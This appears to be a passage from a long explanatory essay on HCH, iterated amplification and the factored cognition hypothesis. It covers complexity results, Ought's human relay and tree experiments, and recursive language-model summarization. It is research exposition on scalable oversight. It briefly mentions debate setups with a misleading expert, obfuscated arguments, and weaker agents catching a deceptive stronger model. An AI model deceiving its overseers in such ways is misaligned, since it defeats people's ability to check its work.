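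The logic is fine, but the argument depends mostly on the first assumption. It amounts to saying that Hugh can always find useful ways to use his assistant, at every level of difficulty, which is close to what needs proving. Christiano also admitted that treating capability as a single scale is only an approximation. He thought there was perhaps as high as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually produce well-behaved, state-of-the-art agents of the kind he was considering.

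He also worked out what this might cost. If training needs Hugh's amplified judgement once for every 10,000 runs of the model, and each judgement costs as much as 1,000 runs, the judgements add 10% to the cost of training. He allowed another 10% for making the training more robust, for a total overhead of 20%. A high branching factor is therefore affordable if the developer can learn enough from few judgements.

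Training N models from scratch takes about N times as long as training one, so the 1,024-round chain would become impractical long before the ten-round tree did. Christiano suggested starting each model from the previous one, or merging them all into a single model that Hugh consults while it is still learning. The merged version has no distinct rounds, so counting levels gives at most a rough idea of its depth.

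### What a model of strong HCH has to learn

A training example for weak HCH consists of a short question and Hugh's short answer. An example for strong HCH has to contain more. In Christiano's meta-execution, the model must account for the agent's memory, any pointers in the message and the remaining budget of operations, and return an updated memory with its reply.

Because a copy of Hugh remembers earlier exchanges, the model can't treat each question as new. If Hugh returns to a copy for a tenth time, the model has to answer as someone who has already worked through nine exchanges. The developer therefore needs examples from the middle of conversations, and these depend on what the model said earlier.

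The proof that strong HCH can solve every problem in R assumes a model that reads everything behind the pointers it is given at once. In practice, a model would more plausibly do what Hugh does, opening one or two pointers, passing others on, and deciding what to open next. This is slower because distillation compresses only part of the recursion, and the model has to carry out the rest each time someone asks it a question.

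For some tasks, no amount of training can remove this work. If a message reads "Sort #1" and #1 contains a million numbers, all million entries of the sorted list have to be written. The model could instead return a pointer to an agent who answers questions about the sorted list, such as which number comes 500,000th, so that only the parts someone asks about have to be built.

The halving strategy for Turing machines shows the same thing on a larger scale. After 100 rounds, the halfway configuration that the model passes to Hugh might fill up to about 2¹⁰⁰ cells. In weak HCH, the model can always write the answers down, though they may be just as hard to work out.

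The number of training rounds needed depends on the budget and how the agents divide it. The budget would be part of a trained model's input, instructing it to answer as a process with that budget would. If each round adds one level, Christiano's budget of 10⁹ operations takes fewer than 30 rounds when the agents form an evenly split tree, but may take nearly a billion when they form a chain. A developer who lets the agents spend their budgets freely may therefore be training towards a process that no realistic number of rounds would reach.

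### Harth's objection to dialogue

Harth thinks that continued dialogue, in which Hugh can return to a copy he has already consulted, may undermine the whole scheme, even without pointers. Suppose training has reached a model A(k) that is more capable than Hugh. In weak HCH, Hugh still has to split up the problem and combine the replies, because each copy answers only one question. In strong HCH, he can give the whole problem to a single copy of A(k) and keep asking it to continue. That copy remembers its progress and is smarter than he is, so it may not benefit from his management.

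If that happens, decomposition disappears from the entire process, not only from the top. In any given round, only Hugh decomposes problems explicitly. Everything below him is inside A(k), and the reason to think A(k) splits problems up is that it learned to imitate Hugh doing so with A(k−1). Once Hugh stops, later models have no decomposition to imitate. The process is then just A(k) training A(k+1), with A(k) allowed to think for much longer.

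Harth accepted that such a scheme might also work. But it would no longer rest on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people who each see little of a problem can solve it together. To keep that basis, researchers need something that discourages Hugh from relying on one copy. They could tell him not to, but then dialogue stops being a pure improvement, because each extra bit of it makes the system more capable but somewhat less secure.

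A rough calculation supports his claim. Suppose Hugh sends ten messages to the same copy in each round, and each message to A(0) is worth an hour of his own thinking. The conversation in round 1 is then worth about ten hours, and A(1) learns to do the same work in a single reply. Ten replies from A(1) are worth 100 hours. After six rounds, a single reply from the model is worth about a million hours, or 114 years, of more or less continuous thought. If we count messages, this process is a tree with branching factor ten, and it grows as fast as one, but nobody has divided the problem into independent parts.

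One reply is that Christiano's general description of iterated amplification requires only a procedure that makes an agent more capable and a procedure that trains a fast model to match the more capable agent. Decomposition is the main candidate for the first procedure, but he says there are many others, and letting a model think for longer could be one. He has also described the method as a series of agents in which each oversees the next. On this reading, Harth has found a different kind of amplification, which is compatible with the general scheme.

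That answers the charge that dialogue breaks the method, but it doesn't restore the argument for trusting the result. In *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, Harth allowed that amplification could work without factored cognition. But he wrote that it would then no longer approximate HCH, so its supporters would need an entirely different argument that it pursues the right goal. I still think it would be too soon to drop HCH altogether.

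In the ideal case, the copy that Hugh keeps consulting is still Hugh with a longer memory, so the training still approximates strong HCH. But the strategy inside HCH changes from many copies who each think for an hour to one copy who thinks for a century. People who trust HCH because no copy works for long would no longer have that reason to trust it.

Limiting how long any copy may work would restore it, and Ought's practice of giving each follow-up to a new worker has this effect. But somebody has to choose the limit. Allowing only one message per copy eliminates dialogue, and setting no limit leaves Hugh with nothing to do. Harth predicted this trade-off, and none of the replies removes it.

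A reader of Stuhlmüller's talk raised a related doubt that also applies to weak HCH. The model is trained only on the top question and the final answer, not on the steps in between. The reader therefore saw little reason for people to break a question they could answer themselves into tiny pieces, since a small group of experts reasoning normally would produce the same training data with less work. The reader agreed that decomposition makes sense when a task is too hard for a person, who can then only divide it and combine the results. Those are the tasks for which amplification needs a tree.

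### Can a physical machine reach the equilibrium?

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that the complexity results are bad news for safety. Here, equilibrium means the point at which the model exactly matches its own amplified version. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, HCH and similar proposals would solve problems outside P.
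3. The existing arguments that these proposals are safe are about their equilibrium policies.

The first two premises imply that nobody can build a machine that implements an equilibrium policy. Together with the third, they imply that the existing arguments don't show that the systems people actually build would be safe.

The commenter noted that this assumes P and PSPACE differ. A few days later, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* raised the result to EXP, which made the assumption unnecessary. The commenter also saw a tension in the proofs, which let Hugh get an answer from the model in one step even though no real model could solve such problems that fast.

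One person replied that P is only an analogy for what people can do. On that reading, the first premise would be that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which seems much less plausible. The commenter answered that the post seemed to mean P literally. The person who had replied said that we should then also take literally the post's assumption that people can solve everything in P. Together with the first premise, that assumption implies that machines can never outdo people, so, on this argument, one of the two must be given up.

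The respondent gave up the assumption about people, because complexity classes limit how work scales and people have limited resources. The distinction also weakens the first premise. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary computer can finish running an exponential-time program if the input is small enough. But no machine can keep up as the inputs grow. The original commenter was willing to say that AI can give only a polynomial speed-up over humans, but a machine that did a million years of Hugh's thinking in an hour would fall well within that limit.

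The respondent also compared the results to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which show that an algorithm finds the best policy given unlimited data, computing power and model capacity. No real system meets those conditions, yet the respondent trusts algorithms with such a proof more than those without one. This seems a fair defence of studying the equilibrium, since a method that fails even under ideal conditions is hard to recommend. But results about the equilibrium don't show how a system behaves when it falls short of it.

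Hubinger accepted most of the argument. He agreed that claims about the equilibrium don't automatically carry over to real models, but he didn't think this counted against the proposals. It means researchers have to find guarantees that also hold away from the equilibrium.

A limited guarantee of this kind follows from the induction at the start of this section. It applies to any set of questions where Hugh, working on one of them with model M, asks M only other questions from the set. If Kennaway's condition holds and M(q) = H(q, M) for every question q in the set, then M agrees with HCH on the whole set, by induction from the smallest questions up. M's answers to questions outside the set make no difference.

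The 77 questions about the permutation form such a set. A small model can match HCH on all of them, even though no machine can match it on every problem in EXP. So the argument from physical limits rules out a perfect model of HCH, but not one that is exactly right on a useful range of questions. It is difficult to establish that a given model is right on the entire range, because one bad answer near the bottom can spoil many answers above it.

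### Is HCH still the target?

By 2023, Christiano no longer expected the existing methods to succeed completely. He discussed them in comments on OpenAI's Superalignment plan, which aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human. A reader had asked whether OpenAI was essentially continuing with debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, and whether other researchers had lost interest in them.

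Christiano replied that amplification and debate were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on. He saw obfuscated arguments as a large part of the obstacle. In these arguments, each step looks plausible, but there is a flaw that nobody can locate. He saw little sign, though, that such arguments were already a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than people.

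He also distinguished his approach from that of Jan Leike, who was co-leading the OpenAI effort. Both approaches split up tasks and train a series of increasingly capable models. The argument for iterated amplification depends on HCH being good, whereas Leike's depends on a team of weaker agents being able to catch a stronger one that tries to deceive them. A developer who follows Leike's argument can therefore use decomposition whether or not the final model resembles HCH.

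Christiano remained positive about decomposition itself, which he considered a core part of the default approach to alignment at all the major labs and more important than ever. His main regret was that his work on it with GPT-3 had been premature. He also preferred to have people judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, which is closer to amplification than rewarding whatever turns out to work. He recognized that this approach wastes anything a model learns about an action's consequences that its overseers don't know. At the time he thought the loss was small in most domains but could grow quickly.

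The same reader asked Christiano for the positive case that HCH is good, given how unreliable human reasoning often is. He didn't give one in the discussion. In his comments, he treats the goodness of HCH as something the argument for iterated amplification needs, and he doesn't say that he was still trying to reach HCH. By then, he seems to have valued decomposition mainly as a way to supervise the next few generations of models, and to have expected anything beyond them to need new ideas.

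## Can many short-lived thinkers match one person who thinks for a long time?

Many short-lived thinkers can match one long-lived thinker on some tasks, such as adding up a million numbers. Nobody has shown that they can do so on hard, open-ended work like designing a rocket. The factored cognition hypothesis is that this is possible too. HCH depends on the hypothesis because the complexity results only cover problems for which Hugh already has a program, and most questions people would like to ask HCH aren't of that kind.

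Ought's version of the hypothesis is that people can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly splitting them into smaller, self-contained tasks. A task is self-contained if somebody can do it without knowing what it is for. If the whole task is a hard physics problem, a worker should be able to do her part without having seen the problem, and perhaps without knowing that it involves physics. Ordinary teamwork doesn't require tasks to be self-contained. At a car company, the engineer who designs the battery knows that it will go into a car, and may have spent twenty years learning about batteries.

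Without a limit on how much each person does, the hypothesis would be trivially true. A hundred people can always do in a month what one person can, because one of them can do it alone while the others do nothing. The question is whether the group can still succeed when each person does only a small part.

### From one thinker to an economy

Zhu's FAQ argues that if each copy of Hugh passes its partial progress to the next, a long enough chain imitates one Hugh who thinks for as long as he likes. These chains can then be the members of the teams that make up Zhu's simulated economy.

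The argument depends on the chain. If a Hugh who thinks for a year would know things that he can't convey in his notes, an economy made of such chains will lack that knowledge too.

A tree can imitate the long thinker with far fewer levels than a plain chain. It can use the halving strategy for Turing machines, with a report on the first half of the thinking in place of the halfway configuration. Thirty levels are enough for about a billion consecutive hours of thinking, or some 120,000 years, while a chain would need a billion levels. The halfway report has to be short in weak HCH, but in strong HCH it can be a pointer to a library.

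Zhu also argues that many tasks split better than they seem to. Work on a mathematical problem, for example, consists of thinking of approaches and trying each one, which usually produces a new problem to handle the same way. Thinking of approaches splits further into looking at particular features of the problem and checking whether Hugh has solved anything similar.

Another defence of the hypothesis is that somebody who spends a hundred years on a problem also breaks it into subproblems, so splitting can't be what distinguishes her from the copy at the top of HCH, who has an hour. That seems right, but they still differ in what they remember. When the lone thinker gets to her fortieth subproblem, she remembers the first thirty-nine, including many details she never thought to write down.

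Zhu's boldest argument is about how far an ordinary mind could get with enough time. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

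2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

At an hour each, two billion years of work would take about 1.8 × 10¹³ copies. A tree in which each copy asks ten questions contains more than that by the 14th level below the top. The ratios are guesses, though, and the person in the argument remembers all two billion years. Even if Zhu is right about her, that wouldn't show that people with an hour each could do the same.

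### A billion days of work

The most concrete estimate of what HCH could do is Christiano's guess that it could get from no calculus to general relativity in ten levels, with one day and ten queries per person. The first level has one person, the second has ten, and the tenth has a billion:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people.

If each thinker works for one day, together they do about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or 3 million person-years. A chain with ten levels would do ten person-days.

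Getting from calculus to general relativity took about 250 years. Three million person-years equals about 12,000 people working full-time for that long, so the amount of work is probably not the obstacle.

It is harder to see how the work would fit into single days. Nine out of ten people in the tree are on the lowest level, where they have one day and nobody to ask. In reply to Christiano, cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people on different levels. The thread contains no answer. The question was reasonable, because general relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, and at some level a person who didn't know calculus that morning has to do something useful with this idea by the evening.

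Christiano said that the answer was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic than he was. His estimate also assumed pointers, so it doesn't apply to weak HCH. With pointers, the copies can write a calculus textbook of any length, and later copies can open the pages they need. In weak HCH, a branch can only return what it learns about calculus as a short answer, so other branches may have to work it out again.

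### Yudkowsky's challenge

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar doubt in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies of an agent that each run for at most one day in total. Each copy starts the day knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how a system of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

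Hessian-free optimisation is a method for training neural networks. It uses second derivatives, which describe how quickly a slope is changing, without writing out the enormous table of them called the Hessian. Yudkowsky admitted that the method was out of date, but he chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for an engineer to use. We can compare a second derivative to acceleration, but someone who doesn't understand calculus is unlikely to come up with a comparison for Hessian-free optimisation.

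He ruled out one answer in advance, which was that the copies might simply operate a Turing machine that runs a smarter program. This excludes the complexity results as a reply. They show that copies who follow simple rules can run any program, but somebody would still have to supply a program that invents optimisation methods, and the copies running it wouldn't understand what it was doing. Yudkowsky compared them to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. (His main concern was that the good intentions of such copies would have no effect on what the program did.)

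He had no such doubts about long-lived people, and thought a civilisation of Paul Christianos could do nice things. But as he understood the proposal, each person could work for only a day, because a developer couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a month. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long. He didn't consider this a strong objection, since he expected that even humans with little time each would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how well mental work can be divided, and wanted to settle it by experiment.

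In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano also argued that calculus is a poor example of knowledge that can't be divided among many people. In his view, people can divide up any knowledge they can formalise, and intuition mainly helps them reach the same conclusions faster. One copy might hold constraint A, another might hold constraint B, and a third could reason about "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing either in full.

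This is a good answer for using calculus, because somebody can check a long derivation one step at a time, but a weaker one for inventing it, where somebody first has to see which definitions are worth having.

The challenge applies to both weak and strong HCH. It is harder for weak HCH because all the definitions and partial results have to fit into short messages. In strong HCH, pointers let a message refer to a textbook of any length, but a copy still has only a day to read it.

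Christiano hoped to see good demonstrations on tasks like this within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he reported reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, but much slower progress than he had hoped. He invited the reader to check again after another year and to count it as further evidence if things didn't look much better.

### How short is too short?

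Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could really fail to match one scientist who thinks for a year. One commenter thought they would probably succeed, but he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, unless they worked like transistors in a computer.

In both comparisons the group has far more time than the individual, about 1,900 years against one year in the first and 190 years against one week in the second. The commenter treated them differently because of the time needed to catch up. Suppose a scientist has five working days and needs two to learn what her predecessors found. She can then add three days of new work, and 84 such scientists can do a working year of 250 days. If catching up takes all five days, no number of scientists is enough.

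Another commenter expected the most interesting scientific and engineering problems to be like this. He described a good search for a solution as having "wide" state, meaning that the thinker keeps in mind where she is, where she has been and what she thought of each option along the way. If this doesn't compress into a note, each scientist uses up her week digesting it. He also worried about branches that should inform each other. A Go program might improve its evaluation of the position while exploring one line of play and use this in the others, but in HCH messages only go up and down the tree.

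Christiano replied that many copies can each hold part of the state. A copy that needs what another branch found can also rerun that branch as part of its own work. This adds little work to training, because the developer never runs the full tree. He acknowledged that it was an open question whether people can work with a state spread across so many copies.

The catching-up problem is worse for weak HCH. In strong HCH, a copy can open just the parts of the record it needs. Zhu hoped shared memory would help in roughly this way when people who don't know calculus have to build a rocket. Dialogue could remove the problem, since a copy that answers a hundred messages has a hundred times as long to learn as one that answers a single message. But Harth objected that one copy would then do the thinking, so the task would not need to be split.

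### Insights and skills that don't split

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* discusses sudden insight. Somebody once gave the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers before house x add up to the same total as the numbers after it. The task was to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500.

The answer is n = 288 and x = 204, and HCH could find it easily by giving each of the 451 possible streets to a different copy. But Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on), which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said it was simple and that he knew the form of the answer as soon as he heard the problem. If he went through any intermediate steps, he couldn't have given them to other people to do.

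HCH might still reach the same result more slowly. Its copies could work out the first few solutions (1 and 1, 8 and 6, 49 and 35, 288 and 204), then look for a pattern and try to prove it. More generally, Christiano suggested replacing a creative insight with a search, in which some copies generate a huge number of ideas and others evaluate them. This applies equally to weak and strong HCH, provided the idea is short. The search also makes evaluation much harder, because some bad ideas will look convincing when there are so many.

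Learned skills may be a bigger problem. After years of reading, a translator has absorbed patterns she couldn't write down, and she can only use them by reading whole sentences. If every copy of her sees just a few words, none of them can translate. Christiano credited this kind of argument to the researcher Wei Dai and accepted that HCH couldn't recover such a skill without relearning it from scratch. He didn't think this was fatal, because HCH is supposed to learn well from whatever data it receives and doesn't need everything one person has picked up.

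Strong HCH can do worse than weak HCH here, though it usually doesn't. The translator can still use their skill in a weak HCH that allows a paragraph per question, but not in Ought's strictest version of strong HCH, which puts even the words of a question behind separate pointers.

### The infinite bureaucracy

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and thinks that experience with real ones is reason enough to expect it to fail. In his view, most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help. They do badly because it is difficult to coordinate people and to draw clean boundaries between their tasks, and good intentions don't change that. (He presented this as a rant and warned that his considered view was usually kinder.)

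One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. She knows little about the law, and her lawyer doesn't know what she wants. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert would. People have had this problem for centuries, with strong financial reasons to solve it, yet he sees no good general solution.

An engineer in the same discussion described teams of ten who constantly had to explain things to each other. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, which only somebody who understood both could notice. He expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

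Rohin Shah replied that HCH differs from a company in several ways. Its copies have no departmental politics. A company has to teach an elaborate way of working to every employee, while a developer only has to teach it to one model. And training could approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, who could use strategies that no company is large enough to use. Wentworth accepted the point about teaching, but said that researchers should then make such teaching central to their proposals and test it on people now. The point about size didn't persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

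Wei Dai argued that shared goals matter more than Wentworth allowed. Economic models attribute most of the cost of organising people to their conflicting interests. If we remove those conflicts from the models, it is hard to see why large firms exist at all.

Wentworth answered that a large part of the difficulty is **credit assignment**, working out which contributions made a result good or bad. People need this information even if they agree about everything. He had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people who were generally not trying to claim undue credit. Somebody else described a shared house that spent hours each week negotiating rules during the pandemic. The housemates then agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house one dollar for each microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. They had trusted each other all along,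 but with a price they could judge how much an outing would burden the others.

Dai agreed that finding out what something costs another person takes detailed work, but argued that HCH has an endless supply of free labour to do it. He asked why shared goals and free labour would still not be enough. Another participant suggested that 90% or even 99% of the copies could work on coordination. Wentworth thought that designing such a system would be about as hard as alignment.

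Free labour adds copies below Hugh but doesn't lengthen his own hour, which may be part of the answer to Dai. The extra labour helps him only if the copies can turn their work into something he can absorb in that hour. In weak HCH he gets a few short answers, while in strong HCH the copies can build him a well-organised library and answer follow-up questions about it. Both versions have the coordination problem, but strong HCH has better tools for dealing with it.

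Wentworth was also more hopeful about arrangements that are possible only in strong HCH. He guessed that copies of himself would refuse to run a bureaucracy but would do fine in something like a society, with small teams, a forum and bounties for solving problems. Members of such teams would probably need to work together for much longer than an hour, though, so the arrangement may not support the claim that many short-lived thinkers can match one person who thinks for a long time.

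### Ten minutes each

Ought gave a chain of people programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. The first player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle, using a shared document for notes and a code editor. A new player then continued from her notes and code. The organisers expected one player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

Ought (2018) reported that by the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, spending about 47 hours in total and solving four. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, and his colleague Owain Evans later put the totals at 103 people and 48 hours, still with four puzzles solved.

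The relays solved only four of the 40 puzzles, but this is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the average puzzle got only 70 minutes of work. One person might have needed that long, so many of the relays ended before anyone could tell whether they would succeed. The longest relay is more informative. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that no player found in their ten minutes. In another relay, players made 13 attempts and missed the correct answer by about 0.00000001.

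One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending her whole turn reading it. She made the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for example, somebody had written that they needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and she could program one without understanding the rest. The hypothesis requires self-contained tasks like this, but the players often failed to create them.

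Wentworth heard that some puzzles were solved by a player who ignored the notes and did everything alone. He and Shah both considered the result predictable but drew different conclusions. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would to solve one hard puzzle, which meant about 1,500 players. He was more optimistic about puzzles that take 45 minutes, and later said he would also have been more optimistic if each player had had half an hour.

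The relay was also an imperfect model of a linear HCH. The players had different skills, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles even with unlimited time. Most were strangers with little practice at working this way, whereas copies of Hugh could all follow a method he had worked out in advance. Ought called the experiments exploratory and found that people needed several attempts before they learned to help the next player instead of rushing ahead. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

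### Trees of people

Ought tested trees with an app called Mosaic that let people split a question into subquestions for others to answer. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

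A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions. Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. The 90-second limit made participants frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The sessions gave a rough idea of the overhead on easy questions, but couldn't show whether a tree can solve questions that its members can't solve alone.

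In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers by splitting up tasks to having them choose between answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that even moderately interesting tasks had needed extremely large trees. In the new design, a judge had to determine a music reviewer's opinion of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to mislead her. She could ask up to six questions. For each question, the experts again gave competing answers, and a different judge chose between them in the same way.

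These trees also grew too large. One ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still didn't produce an answer to the top-level question. Ought therefore let the two experts agree on a single path to explore and concede the rest. That turns the tree into a chain and greatly reduces the work, but it depends on an expert on each side knowing where the disagreement lies, and HCH has no such experts. By October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

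The last of these trials had the clearest numbers. Ought (2020) asked its staff to read Roger Ebert's film reviews and write claims about them that were very likely true or very likely false. An expert then built an argument for each claim, and another expert chose quotes to rebut it. Judges who hadn't read the review each evaluated one step without seeing the others. At depth 0, they saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes from the review. At depth 2, some judged whether quotes supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims supported the main claim. If the judges rejected any step, the claim counted as false.

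| Depth | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 of 51 (55%) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| 1 | 33 of 51 (65%) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| 2 | 34 of 49 (69%) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Evidence from the review helped, but going from depth 1 to depth 2 made no clear difference. Accuracy was only four points higher at depth 2, and with about 50 claims, each percentage has a standard error of around seven points. Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the best results. With three other settings, accuracy at depth 2 ranged from 55% to 67%. Some judges at depth 2 could also read more text than those at depth 1, which should have helped them.

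Some of the mistakes fit the objection that some judgements can't be split into smaller ones. One false claim said that a film featured high-school activists. The review called them "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered across the review, and the opposing expert could quote only 200 characters. In another review, a paragraph was clearly favourable as a whole, although no single sentence in it was. Judges who see a few hundred characters and answer once are much like copies in weak HCH. In strong HCH, a judge could have asked a follow-up question or opened more of the review.

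Ought hoped that a tree of depth 5 would do reliably better than one of depth 2, and eventually that such trees could evaluate claims about whole collections of books. We would learn more about HCH from that comparison than from any of these trials, since HCH relies on depth to solve problems too hard for one person. But Ought went on to work on forecasting and then on Elicit, an AI research assistant.

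## What happens when language models work in chains and trees?

Ought's largest tree of people never reached an answer. Language models work much faster, so researchers can now run trees that would take people too long. On some tasks, models that split a problem among many short contexts have done much better than models that write everything into one long text, especially on problems longer than any they trained on. Going more than one level deep has helped less reliably. None of these experiments implements HCH, because no model in them imitates a particular person who consults copies of herself. Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check.

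### Five puzzles that an algorithm can split

OpenAI ran the first test of iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on five kinds of puzzle that each involved answering questions about a given set of facts. An algorithm played the human's part. It could look up single facts, ask the network subquestions and combine the replies.

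| Puzzle | Question | How the algorithm splits it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does an object end up if a rule rearranges 64 objects up to 63 times? | Ask where it is halfway, then ask where it goes from there |
| Assignments | What is the value of x, given 64 definitions such as x = f(y, z)? | Look up the definition of x, ask for y and z, then look up f |
| Wildcards | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match a pattern like 0??1??? | Ask for the total with the first ? set to 0 and with it set to 1, then add |
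| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point to another in a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there, and add 1 |
| Labels | Each group of connected points has one label. Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for the label from there |

All five are trees, because a question can lead to two further questions. They are close to weak HCH because messages are short and each copy answers once. Every copy can consult the facts, just as every copy could consult the website in the sorting example.

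The algorithm answered a sample of questions with the network's help, and a second network learned to predict the algorithm's decisions. The second network stood in for the algorithm to produce a much larger set of answers, and the main network learned from these. These steps ran together rather than in separate rounds. Nobody supplied correct answers, except for the single facts that the algorithm looked up.

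At first the main network answered at random. It learned to apply a permutation two or three times by copying the algorithm, which could do that without the network's help. Its range then doubled in stages until it could apply a permutation up to 63 times. At each stage the network was a little less accurate than the algorithm working with the network's help. The algorithm with that help was a little less accurate than the network had been one stage earlier, because a single wrong reply from the network can make the algorithm's answer wrong.

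The network learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The algorithm made only 6,000 decisions for the assignments and 24,000 for the shortest paths, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. A person could feasibly make that many decisions but could not supply that many answers. But the algorithm's decisions followed simple rules, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples.

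The shortest-path puzzle also breaks Kennaway's condition that every subquestion must be smaller than the question it comes from. To find the first point on a path, the algorithm asks the network the same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour, and keeps whichever seems closer to the destination. By comparing the network's reply with an alternative instead of just repeating it, the algorithm tends to replace bad answers with better ones. So a question can lead back to itself without ruining the training, as long as whoever asks it has some way to improve on the reply.

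### Summaries of summaries

Novels are a harder test because nobody can compute the correct summary of one. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family to summarize books. The models could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, but the training books averaged over 100,000 words.

A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then joined the summaries in groups of about 10 to 13 and summarised each group, repeating this until one summary was left. Each task also included as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so the model had a rough account of earlier events when it summarised chapter 20. The process is therefore a tree in which every level is also a chain, whereas messages in HCH only go up and down the tree.

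People supplied the training signal by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They didn't have to read the book, because the model had already summarized the parts lower in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of data would otherwise have cost over 50 times as much.

For each of 40 popular books from 2020, two people read the book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and over 15% scored a 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored well below those from individual steps, because mistakes accumulate as the model summarizes its earlier summaries.

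The model mistook an invitation to dance in *Pride and Prejudice* for a marriage proposal. It was given only a passage in which somebody asks for a character's hand, without the rest of the chapter, which makes the meaning clear. The model one level up has no way to check this. In strong HCH it could follow a pointer to the passage and read what comes before it. Pointers would help less with a resentment that builds up through small details over many chapters. If each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, no copy higher up has a reason to look for it.

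Training on the upper levels brought no clear benefit. A model trained only to summarise the opening passages of books and combine those summaries did as well on whole books as one trained on the entire tree. This suggests the skill carries over from one level to the next. However, the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Iterated amplification would distil the tree into a model that summarises a book in one go, but Wu and colleagues didn't do this. Such a model would have needed a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. By 2025, GPT-5's window held 272,000 tokens, enough for most novels. A task that seems to need a tree may therefore not need one when models can read more.

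### Call and return

Both of these projects used a fixed algorithm to split the task, but in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), the model decides how to split it. The model can write a *call*, which starts a new copy of it with only the subquestion in context. When the copy has an answer, it writes a *return*, which sends the answer to the context that made the call and discards everything else the copy wrote. These are the rules of weak HCH without the human, with the size of the context as the limit on messages.

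Yang and colleagues measure the length of the longest single context, which they call local space, separately from the combined length of all open contexts. Only the first has to fit in the model's window, because ordinary storage can hold the contexts that are waiting for a reply. Their main theorem concerns an input of length n and a local space S(n) that is at least n:

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

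The left side contains every problem a program can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side contains the problems a recursive model can solve with local space proportional to S(n). The two infinity signs mean that depth and running time have no limit. If S(n) is a polynomial, the left side is EXP, which matches Hubinger's result for weak HCH. They also prove that no more elaborate arrangement of copies can do better with the same local space, provided the underlying model isn't itself too powerful.

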